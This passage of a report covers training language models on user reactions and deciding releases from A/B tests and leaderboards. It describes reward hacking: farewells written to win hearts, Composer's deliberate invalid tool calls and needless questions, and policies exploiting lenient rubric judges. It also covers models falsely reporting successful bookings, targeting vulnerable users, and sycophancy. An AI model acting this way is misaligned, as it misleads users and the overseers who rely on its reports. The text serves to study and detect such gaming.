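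However, users who don't react may still like the response. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) models a reaction as depending on both whether the user likes the response and whether the user is moved to react at all. Suppose that 60% of users like a chatbot's reply to someone who feels lonely, and one in 200 of those leaves a heart, giving a heart rate of 0.3%. If 90% of users like an answer about tax, but only one in 2,000 of those leaves a heart, the rate is 0.045%. A model trained to predict hearts would score the reply about loneliness nearly seven times as high, although fewer users liked it. Meta's hearts are similarly uneven, clustering in companionship, recommendations and personal writing.

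Reactions are also immediate. A heart left seconds after a piece of medical advice can't reflect whether the advice worked.

Users' written replies contain more detail than clicks do, but the detail is hard to use. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, trained models on what users had asked for in their feedback as well as whether it was positive or negative. This helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

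### Choosing a signal

Han and colleagues looked for a signal that is common enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and correlated with long-term satisfaction. They compared signals by how each related to whether new users of Meta's chatbot were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. An increase of 10 percentage points in the share of first-day responses with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active. The same increase for thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and for thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. The analysis controlled for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but enthusiastic people may still both leave hearts and come back, whatever the chatbot writes.

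Retention seems closer to what the developer wants, but it is harder to train on because a user's return next week depends on dozens of responses and many other factors. Han and colleagues found signals of this kind much harder to predict from a single response. Developers therefore tend to train on a quick signal and use slower ones to check it.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested several signals from users of Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, including whether the user continues the conversation within ten minutes. *Continually improving our agent harness* (Heule and Katz) explains that Cursor tracks how much of its agent's code is still in the user's codebase after fixed intervals. Cursor also has a language model read users' replies for signs of satisfaction, counting a move to the next feature as a good sign and a pasted error report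 as a bad one.

| Signal | Why it may indicate quality | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Heart | The user liked the response enough to react | Users often leave one when saying goodbye |
| Continuing the conversation | The user is interested | The user may be correcting a mistake |
| Accepting a code suggestion | The code looked useful | The user may delete it a minute later |
| Code that persists | The code survived further work | Nobody may have checked it |
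| Tone of the next message | The user describes the result | Most messages express no opinion |

Rewarding a chatbot for hearts and rewarding it for continued conversations can encourage opposite behaviour. The chatbot can earn hearts by closing a conversation warmly, and keep users talking by ending every response with a question.

### Meta's heart reactions

Han and colleagues built their heart predictor from Llama 3 8B, one of Meta's open models. The training set contained a million responses, each with up to ten turns of earlier conversation. Because hearts are rare, the researchers oversampled responses with a heart so that these made up 10% of the set.

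Unlike annotators' comparisons, this data rarely includes two responses to the same prompt, so the predictor may attribute a heart to the response when the user was reacting to the topic or an earlier turn. To see how much this matters, the researchers took a public set of comparisons and kept one response from each pair, labelled only as accepted or rejected. A reward model trained on these single responses was about 3 percentage points less accurate at ranking pairs than one trained on the full comparisons, and the gap became marginal with more than 100,000 examples. This result is encouraging, but labels made by splitting annotators' comparisons are much less noisy than hearts.

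On later conversations, the predictor scored a response with a heart above one without a heart 85% of the time. It was even better at comparing whole models. The researchers averaged its scores over 10,000 prompts for each of ten versions of the chatbot, and the averages correlated at 0.95 with the changes in the rate of hearts that A/B tests had measured. However, none of those versions had been optimised for hearts, so the predictor was still untested as a training target.

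The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. For all three, they gave a weight of 0.7 to a helpfulness reward model and 0.3 to a safety one, but they varied the weight on predicted hearts, using 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million responses | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
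| Average predictor score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

The heart rate rose by 9.7% with the smaller weight (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 19%) and by 28% with the larger one (19% to 37%). The 28% increase was from 0.100% to 0.128% of responses, or one extra heart for every 3,600 responses. The interval for the smaller weight is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although a few enthusiastic users may leave many of the hearts.

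Even if the earlier correlation between hearts and retention were entirely causal, 0.028 percentage points more hearts would raise the odds of a user staying by only about 0.02%.

Helpfulness scores fell by about 4% with the smaller weight and 16% with the larger. The score has no fixed zero point, so only differences between scores are meaningful, not percentages. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap of 0.25 for the larger weight means that annotators would prefer that version's response to one from the version trained without hearts about 44% of the time. For the smaller weight, the figure is 48%.

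### Why farewells paid

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. Users are ready to react when a conversation ends, whether or not they like the farewell more than other responses. The predictor learned to score farewells highly, and the policy learned to write them. The policy answered one user's greeting by saying that it had been nice chatting. When another user typed gibberish, it said goodbye turn after turn. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them.

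The farewells probably received few real hearts. The version with the larger weight wrote about 20,800 more responses per million containing "bye". If each was twice as likely as an average response to get a heart, they would account for only about 21 of the 280 extra hearts. Most of the gain must have come from something else, and Han and colleagues point to a more cheerful tone. The largest increases were in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, and response length hardly changed.

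Han and colleagues report visible gaming (repeated goodbyes) only with the larger weight. But the share of responses containing "bye" nearly tripled even with the smaller one, so counting a suspicious phrase can reveal a problem before someone reading conversations would notice it.

The predictor's average score rose by 18% and 33%, and live hearts rose by amounts statistically consistent with those figures, so the predictor worked fairly well and was not overoptimised. The larger problem was the choice of hearts as the signal, which a more accurate heart predictor would not fix. The predictor was poor at telling factual responses from false ones, and users did not give hearts for the helpfulness that annotators valued.

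Nie and colleagues relied less on users' reactions because they found them noisy even after extensive filtering. Their main reward came from trained annotators' preferences. They ended up using only the predictors of continued conversation and thumbs-up, and only to help select responses for the model to imitate. They consider it an open question how to use such signals effectively in reinforcement learning. Seven of the eight models they released between July 2024 and April 2025 increased engagement in week-long A/B tests, by up to 19.4% on their measure of engagement depth. The tests show that the method achieved Meta's stated goal for these characters, which was engagement, but they don't show that users were better off.

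### Cursor Tab

Cursor trains Tab on the reactions themselves, with no predictor in between. A suggestion that the user doesn't want is distracting, so the model has to learn when to suggest nothing. Jackson and colleagues illustrate the reward with a simple version: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

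$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance therefore earns an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance earns −0.15. The policy maximises its average reward by showing a suggestion only when $p$ is above 25%. A developer who prefers another threshold $t$ can set the two rewards to $1-t$ and $-t$. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on jumps to other places in the code.

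A model can raise its accept rate just by showing fewer suggestions. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) tested filters that hide suggestions a user seems unlikely to want. Accept rates rose by 33% to 48%, depending on the programming language, but the share of users' code that came from completions fell. A model rewarded for its accept rate alone could end up suggesting only closing brackets. Cursor's reward discourages withholding useful suggestions, because hiding one with a 60% chance of acceptance forgoes an average reward of 0.35.

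To train on these rewards, Cursor uses a policy gradient method, which relies on the identity

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\,r(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\big].$$

Here $s$ is the state of the user's code, $a$ is what the model does, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The left side is the change in parameters that raises the average reward fastest. The right side is an average that Cursor can estimate from logged suggestions and users' reactions to them, but only if the current model made the suggestions. So after each update, Cursor has to release the new version to users and collect new reactions, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

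The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its accept rate was 28% higher. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), with fewer interruptions. If the old accept rate was 30%, for instance, the number of unwanted suggestions fell by about 30%.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer carries out whole tasks, reading files, running commands and editing code. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes large-scale reinforcement learning in simulated sessions, with extra rewards for matters such as coding style. Live training adds real users' responses, in a cycle that takes about five hours:

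1. Collect billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version and turn their responses into rewards.
2. Update the model's parameters.
3. Run a set of tests, including CursorBench, which uses real tasks from Cursor's own engineers, to catch any serious decline.
4. Release the new version to users and start again.

The short cycle keeps the training data close to what the current model writes. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on older data would increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

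In an A/B test with Composer 1.5, the agent's edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency fell by 10.3%. Cursor published no baselines or margins of error. If the figures are relative changes, and 10% of follow-ups had been dissatisfied before, the new rate would be 9.7%. That is a small gain, though a company that can release several versions a day could accumulate many of them. Both quality measures also resemble the feedback Cursor trains on, so they are weaker evidence than an independent measure would be.

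Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. One was to make invalid tool calls, such as badly formed requests to read a file, on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, which has the same effect in the policy gradient as giving it a reward of 0. Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns −1, and the model has a 10% chance of succeeding at a hard task. Attempting the task then earns −0.8 on average, which is worse than the 0 for an invalid call. Cursor fixed this by keeping these examples and counting them as failures, so that an invalid call earns −1 and attempting the task is better again.

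In the other case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged it from asking too often, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the editing rate, but did not publish the new formula.

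Tab's reward also gives 0 for doing nothing, which works well because a user who sees no suggestion keeps typing. But a Composer user has asked for an edit, so an unnecessary question wastes their time, and a reward of 0 doesn't penalise that.

### Whether live users expose gaming

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, since it can exploit flaws anywhere in how data is collected or rewards are calculated. But they argue that cheating is more likely to be caught. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users have work to finish and object when the model doesn't do it, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

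The argument works well for faults that users notice quickly and dislike. If Composer writes code that crashes, the user will probably paste in the error within the hour, and the next version can learn from it. Clicks can also be a good guide when users soon find out whether they were right to click. *AIGQ* (2026) describes a system that suggests search queries to shoppers on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, and updates its model daily with rewards based on clicks. In a thirty-day test, the system raised orders by 10.3% and the share of users who returned within a week by 3.7%. A separate ten-day test found that the daily updates increased clicks, but didn't show how much they contributed to the rise in orders.

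However, Cursor's two cases support the argument less than they might seem to. In the first case, a user whose task ended in a broken tool call could be as annoyed as anyone, but Cursor was discarding those examples, so the annoyance never affected training. In the second, Cursor noticed the needless questions by monitoring the editing rate. A complaint corrects the model only if the developer's system records it and turns it into a penalty.

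Microsoft had a similar experience with GitHub Copilot, which also suggests edits as a programmer types. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a model that often wrote the right code a line or more away from where it belonged. Any programmer could see this fault, but the online experiments didn't detect it. The team found it by using the product themselves.

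Reactions also depend on the product around the model. Without changing the model, Microsoft cut the number of dismissed suggestions by 22.4% by not showing ignored suggestions again. Training directly on dismissals would have penalised the model for the interface's behaviour. Microsoft instead trains on grades from a language model and uses acceptances, dismissals and the number of characters that users keep to decide whether a new version is good enough. Cursor also looks for agreement among several live measures when it compares models (Jain, *How we compare model quality in Cursor*).

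Cursor's argument fails altogether when users like the fault, as many did with the flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, or when they never see it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied both situations by repeatedly training Llama 3 8B on simulated users' approval and disapproval. In one setting, users described a harmful desire, such as taking drugs, and approved of responses that supported it, so the model learned to encourage them. In another, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error the user couldn't see. It learned to report that the booking had succeeded, because users reacted badly when it mentioned the error.

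The model could also learn to treat users differently. When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, it learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and behaved properly with everyone else. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. A developer who relied on complaints would receive none, because the users at risk approved of the harmful encouragement.

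These results show what training can do when some users give such feedback, but they don't measure how many real users would. The simulated users were language models, and the prompts often signalled who was vulnerable. But the booking failure doesn't depend on unusual users, since no user can object to an error they can't see. The same problem occurs in code, where an edit that hides an error message or opens a security hole may persist for months while counting as a success.

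Williams and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the model from claiming false successes, but it then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A developer could catch the false claims by comparing them with the tool's log, but that check wouldn't flag the question about the weather, which a user might even appreciate.

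## Deciding a release on A/B tests and leaderboards

A developer can optimise for users' reactions without training on them, by using them to decide which version of a model to release. Releasing the version with the best A/B result is best-of-n sampling applied to whole models instead of single responses. This selects for whatever raises the metric, including faults that users like.

The effect builds up over successive releases. Suppose a developer makes ten variants of its current model, releases the one that scores highest, and makes the next ten variants from that. The best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. After five rounds the score has risen by 7.7 standard deviations, provided each set of variants differs as much as the first. Picking the best of 100,000 variants of the original model would raise it by only about 4.4. So a metric that ranks ten finished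 models well, as Meta's heart predictor did, can still mislead a developer who uses it to choose every release.

### The usual checks before a release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that ChatGPT updates went through in early 2025 and their results for one update that went wrong.

| Check | What OpenAI examined | Result for the April 2025 update |
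|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert trials | How the model felt to experienced staff who talked to it at length | Some testers thought it felt slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide | No test for sycophancy |
| A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down, side-by-side preferences and usage among a few users | Users seemed to like it |

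The safety tests could block a release. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but mostly to track progress.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, over 24 and 25 April, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

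The update combined several changes, involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, among other things. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's published guidelines for its models discouraged it. But nobody had asked the expert testers to look for it, and some of them were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The update had good scores, and OpenAI launched it even though a few testers felt uneasy. The company later called this the wrong decision.

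By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

These events are well established, but OpenAI presents its explanation of the cause as an early assessment. It believes the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the feedback reward probably increased it further because users sometimes favour agreeable responses. OpenAI had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it does so generally.

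Changes that are harmless separately can do harm together. Suppose, for example, that a flattering reply scores 0.3 lower than an honest one on the primary reward and 0.5 higher on each of two new rewards. If the developer adds one new reward with a weight of 0.2 and leaves 0.8 on the primary reward, the flattering reply still scores 0.14 lower overall. If the developer adds both at that weight, leaving 0.6 on the primary reward, the flattering reply scores 0.02 higher, which testing each change separately would miss.

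OpenAI published no comparison with a model trained without the feedback reward, so outsiders cannot tell how much that reward contributed. The system prompt may also have contributed. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the update's prompt, which told the model to match the user's "vibe" and tone.

Whatever the cause, the A/B test was a poor check on this update because it counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down, the same reactions that the new reward had trained the model to earn. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, quotes researcher John Schulman's suggestion that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the response. Both thumbs ratings and A/B tests work this way. Lambert attributes the launch to researchers' habit of trusting what they can measure over a gut feeling. Researchers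 with hundreds of measurements can easily assume that these cover everything important.

OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a fuller account published on 2 May, it changed its release rules so that problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality can block a launch, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to expert trials and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.

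### Sycophancy in 2026 models

OpenAI later trained against sycophancy directly. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) notes that the documentation for GPT-5, released in August 2025, describes a reward meant to reduce it. But many users disliked the new model's manner. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts complaints from people who were attached to GPT-4o and found GPT-5 "neutered".

Developers now measure sycophancy themselves, and their figures can look reassuring. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 on the company's 1-to-10 scale, where lower is better, compared with 1.77 for Opus 5. But Anthropic's definition covers only unprompted excessive praise, agreement or apology.

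Outside researchers have found that sycophancy is still common. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent 60 standard messages to 102 models, including the leading ones of September 2026. Each message described a decision and said which way the user was leaning. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and the researchers found no significant trend since 2024. They had to switch to a newer judge for models added after April 2026, which could hide a small recent change.

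*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested how long models hold a correct position against a persistent user. A language model played the user and wrote a new objection after each reply, for up to 25 turns. The table shows how often the tested models ended up asserting the user's false belief or stereotype.

| Model | False belief, 5 turns | False belief, 25 turns | Stereotype, 5 turns | Stereotype, 25 turns |
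|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

Few real users argue for 25 turns, so these rates don't show how often the models give in during ordinary use. The false-belief figures also include the 2% to 8% of questions on which the model never stated the correct position. Even so, the results show that a short test can mislead a developer about which model is better. On stereotypes, GPT-5.6 Terra was 9 points better than Claude Sonnet 5 after 5 turns but only 1 point better after 25.

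Results from a test run through the programming interface (API) may not match what users of the chat product see. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) put the same prompts to four companies' models through the chat product and the API, and found that social sycophancy differed between the two.

It is less clear that users want sycophancy. In an experiment with 1,500 participants, Conlon and Schwardmann found that people rated a deliberately more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale. The ordinary chatbot was also sycophantic, yet its advice brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together. But the participants were making assigned decisions, such as how to invest money, so the results may not apply to people who confide in a chatbot they have used for months. The 0.07-point difference is also too small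 for developers to rely on A/B tests to keep sycophancy out.

### Picking a winner on Chatbot Arena

Companies also compare versions on public leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a user submits a prompt, sees responses from two unnamed models and votes for one. The Bradley–Terry model converts the votes into scores, with a 20-point lead corresponding to winning about 53% of the time.

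*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million of these contests and 243 models. It found that some companies tested many variants privately and could choose to publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard.

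Suppose 27 variants are equally good and each score has a standard error of 10 points. The highest of 27 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will look about 20 points better than it is. If the variants differ in quality, the winner will usually be better than average, but its score will still be too high.

| Standard deviation of true quality | Winner's average score above the mean | Real advantage | Overstatement |
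|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 5 | 22 | 4 | 18 |
| 10 | 28 | 14 | 14 |
| 20 | 45 | 36 | 9 |

Singh and colleagues tested this by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so chance could easily explain the difference, but a company that published only the higher score would still gain four places. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

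Access to data was also unequal. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (ones anyone can download) received 29.7% combined. Past prompts are useful because users repeat them. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

To estimate how useful the data are, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three mixtures of equal size. They compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, using GPT-4o as the judge. They also tested each version's general knowledge with MMLU.

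| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

A rise in win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% equals about 200 points on Arena's scale, ten times the selection effect calculated above. Singh and colleagues read the flat MMLU scores as a sign of overfitting to the leaderboard. That is possible, but MMLU is multiple-choice, and a model can get better at answering users' requests without learning more facts. A test on open-ended requests from another source would have been more informative.

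### Arena's reply and later changes

Arena replied that its policy had allowed private testing since March 2024 and that any company could use it. Arena calculated that choosing among 50 variants adds only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain disappears as new votes arrive. It also said that the larger gains in the researchers' simulation depended on a spread of scores the researchers had chosen. This objection is fair. The paper also gives conflicting figures for the simulation, about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 from 20 in another. Arena is also right that the experiment with training data used a model as judge, not Arena's voters.

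The deeper disagreement is over what the votes measure. The Decoder quotes Arena as saying that if private testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". But the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew that same week had also done well on users' preferences.

Arena had already tried to separate some of these preferences from quality. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, add style to the Bradley–Terry model. In simplified form, with length as the only style feature,

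$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma z\big), \qquad z = \frac{\ell_A - \ell_B}{\ell_A + \ell_B}.$$

Here $\beta$ is a model's strength, $\ell$ is the length of its response, and $\gamma$ is the effect of length, which the regression estimates from the votes. If $\gamma$ were 1, a 600-token response would beat a 200-token one from an equally strong model 62% of the time, and the correction would keep that advantage out of $\beta_A$.

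Length had the largest effect, ahead of headings, bold text and lists. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini fell below most leading models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Arena later added emoji and tone to the correction, which moved Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick down the ranking. Arena said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta had customised that version for human preference and should have made this clearer.

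Li and colleagues acknowledge that the correction may also penalise responses that are longer because they explain their reasoning. A model can still gain votes by agreeing with users who are wrong, because none of the listed features measures this.

According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena has since September 2025 marked the score of any privately tested model as "preliminary" until the model has enough votes from after its release. This helps, but some of the error remains if the pre-release votes stay in the average. With 3,000 pre-release votes and 2,000 new ones, a 20-point overstatement would fall only to 12 points.

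Arena's rules still allow the practices that Singh and colleagues criticised. Its policy as of October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, lets companies test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw a variant. Arena also shares conversation data from these tests with the companies. However, it has added measures that don't depend on votes alone. Its *Product Changelog* lists a ranking that includes factual accuracy (July 2026) and an index of agents' unauthorised actions and false claims (October).

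### Rules for a release decision

Before seeing any results, a developer should write down which metrics will decide the release, how much each must improve and which declines would rule the release out. Otherwise, someone can usually find a metric that favours the new model. If a developer checks 20 independent metrics and nothing has really changed, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% threshold. At least one of the chosen metrics should be unlike anything in the training reward. The tests should also cover the complete update, with the system prompt and memory that users will have.

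After choosing a winner, the developer should measure it again on new prompts and new users, and base the decision only on the new result. Suppose 27 variants are all 5 points better than the current model. If each measurement has a standard error of 10 points, the highest-scoring variant will appear to lead the current model by about 25 points, but a new test of it will show a lead of 5 on average. Collecting four times as many votes in the original comparison would only halve the overstatement.

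Finally, someone who did not build the model needs the authority to stop a launch on qualitative grounds. This will delay some launches needlessly, because new models often feel odd in ways that turn out to be harmless. Having each objection start a short investigation can limit these delays. The testers collect the conversations that bothered them and describe the fault, and other people count how often it occurs in the old and new versions. OpenAI recognised the problem with GPT-4o within two days of completing the release, so a few days of such investigation might well have been enough to find it beforehand. If the investigation finds nothing but the testers are still uneasy, the developer can release the model to volunteers first and keep the old version ready to restore.

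## Detecting that a score is being gamed

Release checks examine a finished model, but checks during training can reveal gaming while the developer can still stop the run and go back to an earlier copy of the policy. The score being optimised rises whether or not the policy is gaming it, so the developer needs a separate measurement, such as a gold score.

In rubric-based training, a rising score can mislead in two ways. The judge may give credit for criteria that a response doesn't meet, or answers may get worse in ways that no criterion covers. Mahmoud and colleagues designed an experiment that measures these two problems separately.

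### A weak judge, a strong judge and a panel

Researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in four runs, two on about 12,500 medical prompts and two on about 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric. For each subject, GPT-4o-mini was the judge in one run and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B was the judge in the other, with all other settings the same.

A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the policies' responses against the same rubrics, but its marks were not used in training. In science, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria and GPT-4o-mini on 76%, a wider gap than in medicine. GPT-4o-mini gave undeserved credit on 20% of the science criteria and wrongly withheld it on 4%.

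The panel's members are not especially accurate. Measured against human experts' marks, they had macro-F1 scores of 79 to 81, compared with 80 for GPT-OSS-120B and 75 to 76 for GPT-4o-mini. The panel is useful mainly because the policy never trains on its mistakes, and because models from three companies are less likely to share a mistake than models from one.

### The exploitation rate

Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the policy had just learned to satisfy, according to the training judge. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these that the whole panel rejects:

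$$E(t) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, N_k(t)\, J_k(t)}{\sum_k w_k\, N_k(t)}.$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$. $N_k(t)$ is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion at checkpoint $t$ but did not at the previous checkpoint, and 0 otherwise. $J_k(t)$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it, and 0 otherwise. The sums run over all test prompts.

Suppose that at step 100 the training judge gives an answer to the carpet question no credit for blotting (5 points), professional cleaning (3) or cold water (2). At step 125 it credits all three. The panel accepts blotting and cold water, but every member rejects professional cleaning because the answer says only that old stains may need extra help. The exploitation rate is 30%, because the panel rejected 3 of the 10 newly credited points. If one panel member had accepted that sentence, the rate would have been 0, so the measure tends to understate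 the problem.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Larger policies had the same problem. Versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical prompts with GPT-4o-mini, got higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

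The rate is a share, so it can rise when real improvement slows, even if errors don't become more common. The developer therefore also needs to plot the two scores. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the training judge's score kept climbing, while the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then fell to 0.36 by step 450.

Scores on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, marked by GPT-4.1, show a similar difference between the two medical runs.

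| Training judge | Step 0 | Step 200 | Step 350 | Step 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.214 | 0.293 | 0.285 | 0.277 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.214 | 0.303 | 0.319 | 0.316 |

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the policy lost about a fifth of its gain after step 200. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each combination only once, so chance may explain part of this decline. But *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a newer policy, Qwen3-8B, also trained on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the policy's answers to difficult HealthBench questions. Claude's score peaked at 31% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers climbed to 72%. In a science run, Claude's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

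### Three kinds of marking error

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe what caused each of 53,447 undeserved credits, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three categories. The examples below apply those categories to the carpet rubric.

| Error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a criterion | 36% | The criterion says to blot and not rub, but the answer mentions only blotting |
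| Treating something implied as stated | 35% | The criterion requires professional cleaning, but the answer says that some stains need more help |
| Accepting something related but different | 29% | The criterion requires cold water, but the answer recommends a damp cloth |

GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of errors was nearly the same for both judges and barely changed during training. The policies apparently benefited increasingly often from the same few errors instead of from new ones.

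A developer can look for such errors without a panel. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes deleting the part of a response that meets a criterion and checking whether the judge still gives credit for that criterion.

### The self-internalization gap

The panel is expensive, because all three models have to mark every test response at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a signal that uses only the policy's own probabilities. If a policy has learned what the rubrics ask for, it should write much the same answer whether or not it can see the rubric. The self-internalization gap measures how far this is true:

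1. Put the rubric in the policy's instructions and draw ten responses to each of 300 prompts.
2. For each response, compute the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns when it can see the rubric.
3. Compute the same average for the same response with the rubric removed.
4. Subtract the result of step 2 from that of step 3, and average over all the responses.

If a response's log-probability averages −0.6 nats per token with the rubric and −1.0 without it, the gap (without the rubric minus with it) is −0.4. If training raises the average without the rubric to −0.7 and leaves the other unchanged, the gap narrows to −0.1. The negative of this gap estimates the KL divergence per token between the policy with the rubric and the policy without it.

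In each of the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97. Any two curves that rise and then level off will correlate strongly, so the timing of the peaks is better evidence. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak, while the training judge's score peaked at or near the end.

In the medical runs with GPT-4o-mini, across all three policy sizes, stopping when the gap was narrowest would have lost at most 0.13 percentage points of the panel's score, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping at the training judge's peak. The gap was the right signal, but following it would have improved the score only slightly.

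The method works only if the policy can follow a rubric it sees. Here it could, since the panel gave the untrained model 0.75 when it saw the medical rubrics and 0.25 when it didn't. The gap also can't reveal what the rubric omits, because it measures only how closely the policy follows the rubric.

### Better marks for worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for omissions by comparing the base policy with the medical policy trained under GPT-OSS-120B. The three panel models judged pairs of answers to the same prompts, once with the rubric and once without it. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the base policy on 78.4% when they didn't.

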